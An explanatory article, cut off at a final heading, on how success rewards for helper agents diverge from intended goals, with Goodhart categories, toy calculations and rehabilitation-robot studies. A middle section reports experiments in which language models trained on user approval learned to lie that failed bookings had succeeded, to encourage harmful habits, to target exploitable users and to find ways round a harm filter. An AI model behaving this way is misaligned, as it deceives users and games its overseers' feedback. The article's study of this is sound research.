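# Rewarding a helper for another agent's success: how the reward goes wrong and what penalties for intervening do

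## What does it mean to reward one agent for another agent's success?

In research on artificial agents, a helper is a program or robot trained to assist another agent, which may be a person or another program. Engineers often train a helper by rewarding it whenever the assisted agent succeeds or earns a reward itself. With this success reward, they don't have to specify what good help is. The reward is also a proxy, a quantity they can measure and optimise in place of what they want. *Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them* (Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues, 2021) suggests using such helpers to guide self-driving cars so that traffic flows more smoothly, and to rearrange a website around what a visitor seems to be looking for.

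The method belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. An agent is whatever chooses the actions, and its environment is everything those actions affect. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, acts, and receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Training alters the policy so as to raise the return, the sum of rewards over time, in which later rewards usually count for less:

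return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, delaying a reward by ten steps cuts its weight to about 35 per cent.

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of this. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the rewards, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, which depend only on the present state and action. A Markov game extends the model to several agents. Each agent chooses an action and receives its own reward, and the actions together determine what happens next.

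Reward shaping adds extra rewards to guide learning. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows which additions leave the best policy unchanged. Each state s has a number Φ(s), called its potential, and each move from s to s′ earns a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over a whole run, these bonuses cancel to leave a constant that depends only on the starting state, so they don't affect which policy is best. Without further assumptions about the process, any other addition may change the best policy. A penalty for each act of help does not have this form, and designers who impose one want it to change the helper's policy.

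### A door and a walker

The simplest case is a helper that can open a door for a walker whose destination it does not know. Keurulainen and colleagues built a version of this on a 7×7 grid with an L-shaped wall, four possible destinations, and a walker that takes the shortest route to one of them. The helper first observes the first four steps of four earlier walks by the same walker in other layouts. It then sees a new layout and decides once whether to open a shortcut through the wall. Its reward is the walker's own reward (a positive amount for arriving, minus a small penalty for each step) minus a penalty for opening the shortcut.

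The helper never receives the destination as an input, but its reward depends on the destination, so it can still learn from that reward over many episodes. Even a version that saw none of the earlier walks learned to open the wall when all four destinations lay beyond it, and to leave it shut when all four lay on the walker's side. The average return was −5.85 with the wall permanently closed and −5.19 with it permanently open, including the penalty for opening. The helper that had not watched earlier walks reached −4.82. Helpers that had watched them reached −4.66, or −4.59 after some preliminary training on recorded walks, and the best possible policy would have reached −4.47. Using the layout alone therefore achieved roughly half of the possible improvement over the always-open wall.

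That walker can always go round the wall. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) uses a similar grid where the door is the only way through, and it stays open only while the helper stands on a switch that the walker cannot operate. Every arrival in that grid therefore shows that the helper helped. If the walker can go round, it will often arrive unaided, and the helper still collects the arrival reward.

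### Three ways to pay a helper

Rewarding a helper here only means adding to a number that the helper is trained to increase. That number can come from the assisted agent's own reward, an event that counts as success, or the assisted agent's approval.

The most direct method is to give the helper the same reward as the agent it assists. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Training an Interactive Helper*, tried this with two agents on a strip of five cells. Objects of two classes appear at the ends of the strip. Collecting one class earns 1 point and collecting the other loses 1, and only the assisted agent observes which is which. The assisted agent also loses 0.1 points for each move it makes. After every episode, training adjusts both agents to increase the assisted agent's reward. The helper learned to infer that the first object's class was good if the assisted agent collected it,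 and that the other class was good if the assisted agent stayed still. An agent working alone averaged 5.99 points out of a possible 10 and made about 29 moves per episode. With the helper, the assisted agent averaged 9.29 points and made about four moves. By the end of training, it would leave a good object beside it and wait for the helper to cross the strip and fetch it.

When a helper receives a copy of another agent's reward, that reward doesn't show which of them earned it. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019) describes a similar collecting task that the same researchers ran on a larger grid. When the assisted agent could move without penalty, the helper's actions brought in 1.3 of a joint reward of 4.6. When the assisted agent was penalized 0.4 for each move, the helper's actions brought in 3.2 of 3.6. The pair did better in both conditions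 than the assisted agent alone, which scored 4.0 and 1.2 respectively. The small movement penalty shifted most of the work to the helper. Whether that is good help depends on what the designer wanted, which the joint score doesn't show.

A designer can instead reward the helper when an observable event signals success. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained one of their comparison helpers this way, with a reward each time the walker reached its apple, and the walker then always succeeded. This method needs only a detector for the event, but someone still has to decide which event counts. In *Smart Help* (2024), a study of simulated household robots, the helper gets 20 for finishing a goal of the agent it assists and loses 30 if that agent could have managed the goal alone. When both terms have full weight, unneeded help therefore earns a net reward of −10. The designers could write this rule because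 in simulation they knew both the goal and what the assisted agent could do.

When nobody can write down the reward or detect success, the helper can still be rewarded for a person's approval. The person scores the helper's behaviour as it happens, or compares two recorded runs and picks the better one. Woodward and colleagues consider these forms of feedback limited, because a single score carries little information and a fixed format may not suit the situation. For example, someone teaching a robot to unload a dishwasher may need only to point at the right drawer. Unlike the other two rewards, approval reflects what the assisted agent thinks of the help, which may not match whether the help worked.

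### Why designers use success rewards

All three are attractive because nobody has to tell the helper the goal. Franzmeyer and colleagues point out that people's goals are hard to express fully and may be ambiguous or contradictory. Handwritten reward functions are easy to get wrong, and untrained users cannot be expected to revise them repeatedly. Demonstrations avoid the need to write a reward function, but they take effort, and a person giving one often cannot tell which part of the task the helper is unsure about.

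A trained helper can work without being given the goal, but computing its reward during training requires access to the goal. Franzmeyer and colleagues class the copied reward as a supervised method because it requires the assisted agent's reward function. Woodward and colleagues address this by training the helper beside an artificial agent that observes the task, then putting a person in that agent's place. In their user study, people scored significantly higher with the helper than without it. The method works to the extent that the artificial agent behaves like the people who replace it. The researchers kept all communication within the physical environment (moving, waiting, picking things up), hoping to make the two alike.

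A helper has no task of its own, whereas each member of an ordinary team has a task and earns reward for doing it. The helper's reward depends on how things go for another agent, and often it can act only on that agent's surroundings. The helper must also infer the goal, which the other agent already knows. Assistance games formalise this asymmetry by having the helper and a human share a reward function that only the human knows at first. In the experiment by Keurulainen and colleagues, the walker is not aware that a helper exists. Its policy stays fixed, so the helper experiences the walker's behaviour as part of the environment, like the position of the wall.

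A helper rewarded for another agent's success can do that agent's job itself without neglecting anything its reward measures. This differs from a team member who does a colleague's job, who has usually neglected their own work in a way that shows in the results.

### Goodhart's law

R is the helper's total reward over an episode, and U is the intended objective, which covers everything the designer wants from the help, including whatever the reward leaves out. U affects the helper's training only through R. In the door example, R might be the number of arrivals. U might include arrivals too, but also that the walker still knows its way around the next day and that doors that should stay shut do.

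In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) opens with the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and distinguishes four ways this happens.

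Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form. If R equals U plus random noise, then picking the highest R also picks favourable noise. Of a hundred door-openers, the one with the most arrivals probably also drew some easy walkers. Suppose U and the noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Then a helper whose R is 10 points above average will, on average, have a U only 5 points above its average. The winner's score overstates how good it is, but the winner is still the best choice, as Garrabrant notes in his earlier *Goodhart Taxonomy*. One critic, in *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, doubts that this belongs under Goodhart's law, since any imperfect measure brings this error and nothing unexpected has gone wrong. The objection seems fair as a point about the name, but the case is still worth including because it shows that a gap between R and U does not by itself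 make optimising R a mistake.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes R to values at which the old relationship no longer holds. Opening more doors helps walkers up to a point, but the helper with the most arrivals has also propped open the fire doors. In a small model by Garrabrant, R and U are correlated across ordinary episodes and each averages zero, but every possible episode lies inside the disc R² + U² < n, for some large n. Suppose we draw k episodes at random and keep the one with the highest R. While k is modest, increasing it tends to raise both R and U. As k grows without limit, R keeps rising but U falls back to its average, because the chosen episode approaches the edge of the disc at R = √n, where U is zero. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that this form is harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

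In causal Goodhart, the optimiser raises the proxy in a way that bypasses whatever made it correlate with the goal. Walkers who know a building arrive quickly, so quick arrival is a sign of knowledge, but a helper can open a shortcut that makes walkers arrive quickly without teaching them the building. Rewarding a helper for approval can fail in the same way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of models that learn to score answers, describes a hypothetical scoring model that has learned to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Optimising against its scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

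Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. For example, a visitor notices that the helper opens doors for anyone who seems to be heading for the exit, and walks towards the exit to get into a locked office on the way. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the cobra effect, named after a story from colonial India, which they say may be legend, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to kill. In this effect, an incentive gives an agent a stake in the metric, and the agent finds a cause of the metric that whoever set the incentive had overlooked. This is the closest fit to a success reward in their classification, with the designer as the authority and the helper as the breeder. The fit is inexact because the breeders had their own goals before anyone offered them money, whereas a helper trained from scratch has only R to go by. With enough search,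 the helper can find the overlooked cause without being hostile. Another agent can also upset a proxy without hostility. *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* describes "accidental steering", in which one agent changes the system in ways that another did not anticipate, even though their goals may agree.

The forms often occur together, but more optimisation affects them quite differently. With well-behaved noise, more optimisation keeps helping, though by less than the score suggests. The 2024 analysis of Goodhart's law shows that the damage depends heavily on rare, large errors. When the discrepancy between measure and goal follows a normal distribution, the damage is slight. When it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's own, enormous errors are more common than enormous successes. The measure and the goal then become negatively correlated among the highest-scoring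 cases, so a still higher score tends to mean a worse outcome. A helper that can open one door, once, probably has few ways to score very high while doing very little good. A helper with more freedom to act has more of them, and stronger training is more likely to find them. The question for any particular helper is therefore when raising R stops raising U.

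## How does the helper's reward come apart from what was intended?

A success reward R depends only on whether the assisted agent succeeded in an episode. The intended objective U usually also depends on who did the work, whether the agent needed help, what the agent can later do on its own, what happened to others, whether the measured success was what the designer wanted, and whether the helper changed the agent's goal or judgement to make success easier. A helper can raise R while making the outcome worse in any of these respects. Each of these gaps between R and U corresponds, at least roughly, to a form of Goodhart's law.

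### What the reward leaves out

A helper that steers a walker chooses the right turns itself, so, as with the shortcut, arrivals improve without the walker learning the building. This is a form of causal Goodhart that Manheim and Garrabrant call intermediary intervention, because the optimiser acts on a link in the chain between the goal and the measure. Who chose the turns matters only if U includes something like the walker's knowledge, so steering is the right help if, for example, the building is on fire.

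R also counts arrivals that would have happened anyway. If a walker arrives 60 per cent of the time alone and 80 per cent of the time with help, the helper gets credit under R for all 80. If nothing the helper does can alter the 60, subtracting it would lower every policy's score by the same amount and leave their order unchanged. But failing to subtract it adds to the regressional error when a designer compares helpers with different walkers. And if needless help has a drawback that R leaves out, such as irritating the walker, the helper gains no reward by holding back.

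The gap in later ability looks more like extremal Goodhart. An agent can learn from a little help, so at first more success now goes with more success later. Past some point the help replaces practice, and the relationship reverses. Manheim and Garrabrant call this version a change in regime.

Effects on others follow a similar pattern. Opening one door rarely bothers anyone, so the designer leaves bystanders out of the reward, which then includes no penalty for the propped-open fire doors. Several helpers can also cause harm that none of them could cause alone. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives a small model in which increasing a metric becomes harmful past a threshold that no agent can reach alone. For example, if a corridor jams when more than ten people a minute pass through it, three helpers who each send four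 people a minute will jam it. Testing one helper at a time would not reveal the problem.

The measured success may also differ from the success the designer wanted. A helper rewarded whenever a sensor at the exit fires can learn to trip the sensor. Manheim and Garrabrant class this as causal Goodhart too. They call it metric manipulation and give the example of a teacher who changes the marks instead of teaching.

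Finally, the helper might persuade the walker to want the nearest room. Arrivals go up, the sensor works properly, and the walker agrees that it got where it wanted to go. *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* calls this goal co-option, where one agent modifies another's reward function or exploits a quirk in it. Goal co-option belongs with adversarial Goodhart. With the other gaps, a designer could at least ask the walker whether the help was any good, but here the helper has changed the walker's answer too.

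A failure can fit more than one type of Goodhart effect. Takeover, for example, is causal Goodhart when judged by who did the work and extremal Goodhart when judged by what the agent can do afterwards.

### An invented example

Suppose a helper has three possible policies for a task that the assisted agent will later face again alone. The invented numbers below give the probability of success now, with the helper, and later, without it.

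| What the helper does | Success now | Later unaided success | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.62 | 1.22 |
| Gives hints | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.55 |
| Takes over | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.45 |

A helper trained on present success takes over, because taking over gives the highest present success, 0.95. If U is the sum of present and later success, hinting is the best policy. Present and later success both rise between doing nothing and hinting, so a designer who had watched only helpers that did no more than hint would conclude that present success was a good proxy.

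The sum gives a later success the same weight as a present one, and the result depends on that weight. If later success has weight w, hinting beats takeover when 0.80 + 0.75w is greater than 0.95 + 0.50w, which requires w above 0.6. With a discount factor of 0.9, anything five or more steps away has a weight below 0.6, so a helper whose reward includes later success may still take over if the later attempt is that far away. If the agent will instead face the task alone three more times, each at full weight, takeover scores 2.45 and doing nothing scores 2.46, so the agent would have been slightly better off without a helper.

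### Why optimising a proxy first helps and then hurts

Optimising a proxy often improves the real objective at first and then damages it. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explained this pattern geometrically for Markov decision processes.

A policy's occupancy measure lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. It is a point in a space with one dimension for every pair of a state and an action. The points for all policies fill a solid with flat faces, and every corner belongs to a policy that never randomises. A policy's return is the sum, over all these pairs, of frequency times reward. A reward function is therefore a direction in the space, and a policy earns more the further its point lies in that direction. The mismatch between R and U is the angle between their directions, after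 removing the parts of each that add the same return under every policy. If the angle is zero, R and U rank all policies identically.

Training on R moves the policy roughly in the direction that increases R fastest. Inside the solid, the policy moves straight along R, and U also rises as long as the angle between R and U is below 90 degrees. Eventually the path hits a face and can't continue straight, so it follows the face in a direction that still increases R but may decrease U. It then hits another face and turns again. After each turn, R rises less per unit of distance, and there is a new risk that U will start to fall.

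The invented example is small enough to work through exactly. The helper makes one choice among three policies, so the solid is a triangle with doing nothing, hinting and taking over at its corners. The angle between present success and the sum is about 42 degrees. A helper that starts by choosing each option a third of the time has a U of 1.41. Moving in the direction of R mainly shifts probability from doing nothing to taking over, until the probability of doing nothing reaches zero. The helper then hints 36 per cent of the time and takes over 64 per cent, and U has risen to 1.49. From here the only way to increase R is to replace hints with takeovers, which raises R from 0.90 to 0.95 but lowers U to 1.45.

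Karwowski and colleagues built small environments (grids, cliffs, trees and randomly generated processes), drew random pairs of reward functions, and trained on blends of the two while varying how hard they optimised. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased in 19.3 per cent of experiments. The pattern therefore doesn't need a specially chosen example. But the 19.3 per cent figure doesn't estimate how often success rewards fail, because nobody designed those reward functions with a goal in mind.

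The geometry also gives a rule for stopping early. If the designer knows that the angle between R and U is at most θ, training should stop when the next stretch of the path would gain less R per unit of distance than sin θ times the length of R. Up to that point, no objective within the angle θ of the proxy has lost anything. In the example, with θ set to the true angle, the rule stops at exactly the mixture where U peaks. A designer who wrongly believed the angle was below about 25 degrees would train all the way to takeover without any warning. Even the correct stopping point reaches only 1.49, while hinting every time would give 1.55, which no point on this path reaches.

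In the experiments of Karwowski and colleagues, the rule always prevented the fall, but on average it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the true reward, depending on the environment. The rule is pessimistic by design, because it stops as soon as any objective within the angle would start to fall, even though most would still be rising. The researchers recommend it mainly where avoiding the fall is essential.

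### What later work has changed

Karwowski and colleagues measured a proxy's failure against the best point on the training path, but later research has measured it against a reference policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, assumes only that R and U correlate in the situations that some ordinary policy produces. In its traffic simulation, the policy that exploited the proxy made cars stop indefinitely on motorway slip roads. Human drivers hardly ever do that, so the correlation in ordinary traffic gave no information about that behaviour. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, counts a policy as reward hacking when optimising the proxy leaves U lower than under the reference policy.

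Whether a helper's behavior counts as reward hacking then depends heavily on the reference it is compared with. If the reference is a helper that does nothing, the takeover in the invented example isn't reward hacking, because it scores 1.45 and doing nothing scores 1.22. But the takeover still reduces the agent's later success from 0.62 to 0.50, and it is worse than hinting.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose adding a penalty to the reward when the policy strays from the reference policy. The penalty's weight is σ√(1 − r²), where r is the correlation and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward. The square root is 0.44 when r is 0.9 and 0.87 when r is 0.5, so a weaker proxy brings a larger penalty, which keeps the policy closer to the reference. The method gives the designer a lower bound on how much U improves. Early stopping on the angle doesn't need this bound, but it doesn't provide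 one in this form either. The reference can't be a helper that does nothing, because the formula's measure of distance becomes infinite as soon as the trained helper does something the reference never does. The method therefore needs a reference that already helps sometimes.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example of why checking a proxy reward on ordinary behaviour can mislead. A system produces three outputs with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed proxy reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The better of the two common outputs scores higher than the other, but the rare output scores highest even though it is the worst. If we draw several outputs and keep the one with the highest score, average acceptability rises from 0.74 with one draw to 0.84 with five, then drops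 to 0.47 with a hundred.

U may also never rise at all. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal reasoning model trained with a proxy that scored surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward hovered around zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. Early stopping would not have helped, because there was no early gain to keep. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), adds that failures in large models usually produce outputs that look good to the evaluator but miss what the developers wanted, and rarely look like a collapse on the task. When a helper's evaluator is the person it helps, that person may not notice the failure.

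### Training on the user's approval

When a helper is rewarded for the assisted agent's approval, that agent judges its own helper. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left adversarial Goodhart out of its results because it considered its models too weak to manipulate a proxy, but it warned that stronger models might. Two years later, a fairly small model trained on simulated users' ratings learned to do so.

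Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers. Other language models played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round of training, the top sixteenth of conversations served as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones, imitating the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chat product. The researchers generated about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds:

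- a user with a problem such as gambling or drinking talks to a chatbot therapist;
- a user asks for a booking, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see;
- a user is undecided about doing something harmful for the first time;
- a user asks a political question that reveals their own opinion.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapist encouraged the gambling or drinking because these simulated users gave higher ratings to replies that supported what they wanted to do. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. The adviser left out the drawbacks of the harmful action, which made users much more likely to take it. In the political conversations, the model agreed with even the most extreme views.

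In the booking case, the user is satisfied but has no ticket, so the measured success isn't real. In the advice case, the model influenced the user's decision because that decision affected later ratings. The simulation gave users who chose the harmful action a good experience, and they then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. This comes close to changing the assisted agent's judgement. Williams and colleagues prefer to call both cases "feedback gaming", and they reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to what people want. So by their account, the experiment isn't evidence that a helper permanently changed anyone's goals.

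The model also learned which users to exploit. When only 2 per cent of the therapy users rewarded harmful replies, it behaved badly with them and properly with nearly everyone else. In another version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only later in the conversation. After training, 75 per cent of its conversations with exploitable users were harmful, against 20 per cent with the rest. The model could also use an arbitrary cue. It learned the harmful behaviour faster when exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue than when the exploitable users' profiles described them as gullible.

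The model didn't need to plan a strategy in advance for any of this to happen, because the training method sampled replies at random and reinforced whatever scored well. Early stopping in its usual form wouldn't have helped. The researchers trained until user satisfaction levelled off and then evaluated the version with the highest satisfaction, as a company probably would, and that version had the harmful behaviour. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity mostly failed to detect it. The harmful models often scored about the same as the original, and when only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, there was no difference.

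The obvious weakness is that there were no real users. The booking tool always failed, and the researchers concede that rewarding users for harmful choices is unrealistic. They argue that the targeting result makes realism less important, because the model can find users who respond this way even if they are a small minority. That seems a sound argument that the failure can happen, but it doesn't establish how often it would. The result is not limited to one model, since the same behaviours emerged in three sizes of Google's Gemma-2, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

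*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) provides newer evidence, but from models that were given instructions rather than trained for approval. In conversations about public policy, another language model labelled 30.3 per cent of replies as containing manipulative cues when the instructions explicitly called for manipulation, and 8.8 per cent when they did not. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the most common cues, yet people who received them were less likely to change their beliefs in the model's direction. People changed their beliefs more often when the model vilified other groups. If these associations are causal, training a helper on belief change would favour some forms of manipulation over others, and a count of manipulative cues would be a poor measure of the helper's influence.

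### Can a designer add the missing terms?

If R leaves things out, a designer can try to add them. In the invented example, adding later success at full weight makes the helper hint instead of taking over. Two theoretical results, both summarised by Karwowski and colleagues, limit what one can expect in general. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) showed that a proxy built from only some of the features that matter can, under certain assumptions, lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes. Skalse and colleagues (2022) showed that, for any environment and true reward, no non-trivial proxy is guaranteed to be safe from hacking. Both results concern guarantees, so they don't show that adding a particular term is pointless. In practice, the term's usefulness depends on whether a designer can measure it in time to train on it.

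The helper's share of the work is the easiest thing to collect data on, because the system can log every action the helper takes, but calculating the share from the log is harder. Woodward and colleagues could divide the joint score because one agent or the other collected each object. If two agents carry a table together, neither has a separate share. One well-chosen hint may also contribute more than an hour of steering.

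Whether the agent needed help depends on what would have happened without it. In a simulator, the designer can rerun the same episode with the helper switched off. A person can't repeat a task as if they had never done it, so the designer can instead withhold help at random and compare averages. This shows whether help was useful for people of that kind, but not whether a particular person needed it on a particular occasion.

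An agent's later unaided success can be measured, but this requires waiting, removing the helper and running many attempts. With the probabilities in the invented example, separating hinting from takeover by two standard errors in later success takes about 28 unaided attempts under each policy, and separating hinting from doing nothing takes about 100. The helper's policy keeps changing during training, so the results describe an earlier version of it. The later test is also a proxy, and a helper could raise the score by drilling the agent on that test alone.

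In a simulator, the designer can account for the helper's effects on others by adding a reward term for every bystander they think of, but outside a simulator someone first has to find out who the bystanders are.

Checking that measured success is real success usually requires a better judge, such as an expert, who is too expensive to consult about every episode. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using such judgements to estimate the angle between proxy and objective, which needs only a sample. But the sample has to come from the optimised helper. In the example with the rare bad output, fifty draws from the original system would miss that output about 36 per cent of the time, even though the system would produce almost nothing else after hard optimisation.

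Williams and colleagues tried something close to adding a missing term. They had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge each conversation for harm, and removed the harmful ones from the training data. This often reduced the harmful behaviour, though none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, a lie users would have discovered. The model learned instead to steer users away from booking with a lie they probably wouldn't have discovered. The judge was worse at spotting this, even though its instructions explained that users couldn't see the tool's errors. Mixing in safety training data did little to reduce the harm, even when it was 75 per cent of the data, but improved the model's scores on the published tests. Manheim calls the general pattern finding the "nearest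 unblocked strategy", in which an optimiser stays within a constraint until it finds a way round it.

A change in the agent's goal or judgement is the hardest to write as a penalty term. The designer can read an artificial walker's goal before and after the helper acts. For a person, the designer could record what they want at the start and penalise the helper for any departure from it, but good advice often changes what people want, and teaching is supposed to change their judgement. The term would have to penalise persuasion that merely makes the person easier to satisfy, without penalising persuasion they would endorse. Asking them afterwards doesn't settle which kind it was, because the helper has already influenced the answer. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours systems that learn each user's preferences, but acknowledges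 the danger that over a long interaction the system's objectives become the user's own preferences, which it calls preference laundering. The paper argues that this could happen but doesn't measure it. If it did happen, approval, repeat use and stated satisfaction would all go up.

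## What happens when the assisted agent adapts to its helper?

The walker in the door example had a fixed policy, so the helper could change its route but not how it made decisions. Many assisted agents, including people, learn. When help makes success likely whether or not the agent tries, effort improves its chances less, so the agent tries less. The helper's actions then make a bigger difference to the outcome, and a success reward reinforces them more strongly.

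Some invented success probabilities show how the loop closes:

| | Agent tries | Agent doesn't try | What trying adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Help | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| What help adds | 0.35 | 0.70 | |

Suppose the agent tries only if trying raises its chance of success by more than 0.10. Trying adds 0.40 without help but only 0.05 with help, so the agent stops trying when it is helped. The helper's gain from acting then doubles from 0.35 to 0.70. The chance of success has still risen from 0.60 to 0.90, so nothing in the reward indicates a problem.

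If the helper's penalty for helping were 0.50, the pair could settle into either of two stable habits. In one, the agent keeps trying because it gets no help, and the helper stays out because helping an agent that tries isn't worth the penalty. In the other, the agent has stopped trying, which makes helping worth the penalty, and the agent has no reason to start again while the help continues. What happened early in training could decide which habit lasts.

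This can happen when only the agent's effort falls and its skill stays intact. The effort may return as soon as the helper leaves. If the agent also gets worse through lack of practice, its unaided success drops below 0.60 even when it tries, and help becomes more valuable.

### An agent that learned to wait

In *Training an Interactive Helper*, Woodward and colleagues wanted the assisted agent to delegate to its helper. Each episode of their collecting task lasts 100 steps and includes twenty objects, ten of them good on average. Only the assisted agent receives a penalty of 0.1 for each move, which the researchers added to make any delegation easy to see. Once the helper reliably collects the good objects, the assisted agent gains nothing by moving and still receives the penalty.

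Training ran for 10,000 updates of 100 episodes each and went through three phases. First, the assisted agent learned to collect good objects itself. Next, the two agents learned to communicate, and both collected. In the last phase, the helper took over nearly all the collecting, and the reward from the assisted agent's own actions fell from its earlier peak. The assisted agent still made a few moves, mostly near the start of an episode, when the helper needed to find out which class was good.

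The assisted agent's average reward was 3.30 higher than that of an agent trained to work alone. It made 25.5 fewer moves, each with a penalty of 0.1, so saved moves account for 2.55 of the gain and better collecting for the other 0.75. About three quarters of the measured benefit therefore comes from avoiding the move penalty, which doesn't apply to the helper. This also explains why the assisted agent would wait for the helper to fetch an object right beside it. If the helper's moves had carried the same penalty, an agent one cell away would have lost 0.1 by taking the object, while a helper at the far end of the strip would have lost 0.4.

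Woodward and colleagues considered the delegation a success and were working towards more of it. They wanted the assisted agent to signal by taking a single step towards the first good object, then leave even that object to the helper.

If the assisted agent represented someone who needed the exercise, or who would have to collect objects alone the next day, the same behaviour would be a failure, but the joint reward would be identical. Removing the helper after training would show whether the assisted agent could still collect objects, but the paper reports no such test. The comparison with a lone agent doesn't test this, because that agent had trained alone from the start.

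*A Framework to Describe, Analyze and Generate Interactive Motor Behaviors* (Jarrassé, Charalambous and Burdet, 2012) describes the choice with cost functions. Two agents perform a physical task together, and each minimises some mixture of error and effort. In what the paper calls a master–slave relation, the master minimises its own error and effort, and the slave serves the master's needs without counting its own effort. The reward in the collecting task has this form. According to the paper, a teacher differs from a slave only in that it keeps its own effort down, so that the student has to do more.

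### Patients who let the robot lift

Woodward and colleagues chose the 0.1 penalty, but people tend to avoid effort even when no designer penalizes it. Researchers have measured the effects of this tendency in people practising arm movements with a robot after a stroke.

Wolbrecht, Chan and colleagues (2008), in *Optimizing Compliant, Model-Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation*, tested a powered arm support on 11 people with lasting arm impairments. Each participant moved a hand to follow a target on a screen. The robot used the tracking errors to learn how much force the arm needed at each position, and supplied that force. In one test, the target moved back and forth 20 times between two points 30 centimetres apart. By the end, the robot was carrying nearly all of the arm's weight, however severe the impairment, even though participants had been told to move actively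 throughout.

A common explanation is that the human motor system keeps down a combined cost of error and effort. A simplified version of this idea shows why the takeover was almost complete. Let the robot carry a share h of the arm's weight and the patient a share p, so that the shortfall is 1 − p − h. If the patient minimises shortfall² + cp², where c is the cost of effort, then

p = (1 − h) / (1 + c)

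and the shortfall is c(1 − h) / (1 + c). Whenever c is above zero, some shortfall remains until h reaches 1. A robot that adds force in response to any shortfall will therefore keep adding it until it carries the whole arm. A small c only makes this take longer.

Wolbrecht and colleagues' remedy was to make the assistance decay while errors were small. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer (2009), in *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury*, describe a family of controllers that change their assistance after each movement using a forgetting factor f and a gain g. In the simplified model, the new share is

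new h = f × h + g × shortfall

With f = 1, the robot forgets nothing and ends up carrying everything. With f = 0.9, g = 0.5 and c = 0.25, the robot settles at carrying 50 per cent and the patient 40 per cent, which leaves a shortfall of 10 per cent. For a patient who finds lifting harder, with c = 1, the robot carries about 71 per cent and the patient about 14 per cent. A robot that forgets therefore gives more help to patients who need more, but a small shortfall remains.

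The experiment gave much the same result. With decay on, the robot's assistance rose linearly with the severity of the impairment, and the average tracking error stayed under 2 centimetres. In a separate test, all 11 participants reached every target with the robot's help. A reward for reaching targets would therefore not have distinguished a controller that shared the lifting from one that took it over.

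Even with the decay, a patient who did nothing would still reach the target, though less accurately. Wolbrecht and colleagues had set the decay rate by asking pilot participants to stay passive and increasing it until the robot could no longer bring their arms to the target. They then used the fastest rate at which it still could.

Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, had already derived a controller of this type for walking. They used a robot to simulate an impairment in one leg while healthy people walked on a treadmill, then looked for the assistance that best balanced walking error against the amount of robot help. The solution contained a forgetting factor, so this kind of decay follows from penalizing the robot's own assistance, much as an intervention penalty does.

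Decay doesn't remove the problem entirely. In *Effect of visual distraction and auditory feedback on patient effort*, Secoli, Milot and colleagues (2011) used a controller with a forgetting term and analysed data from 13 people tracking a target with an arm weakened by stroke. Participants supported about half of the arm's weight themselves. When they also had to watch for symbols in the corners of the screen, their share fell to about a quarter and their vertical tracking error doubled. Adding a beep that repeated faster as the error grew brought both measures back close to their original levels, and participants spotted symbols just as well. In the simplified model c is a constant, but these patients' willingness to make an effort evidently depended on attention and feedback.

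### Does doing less harm recovery?

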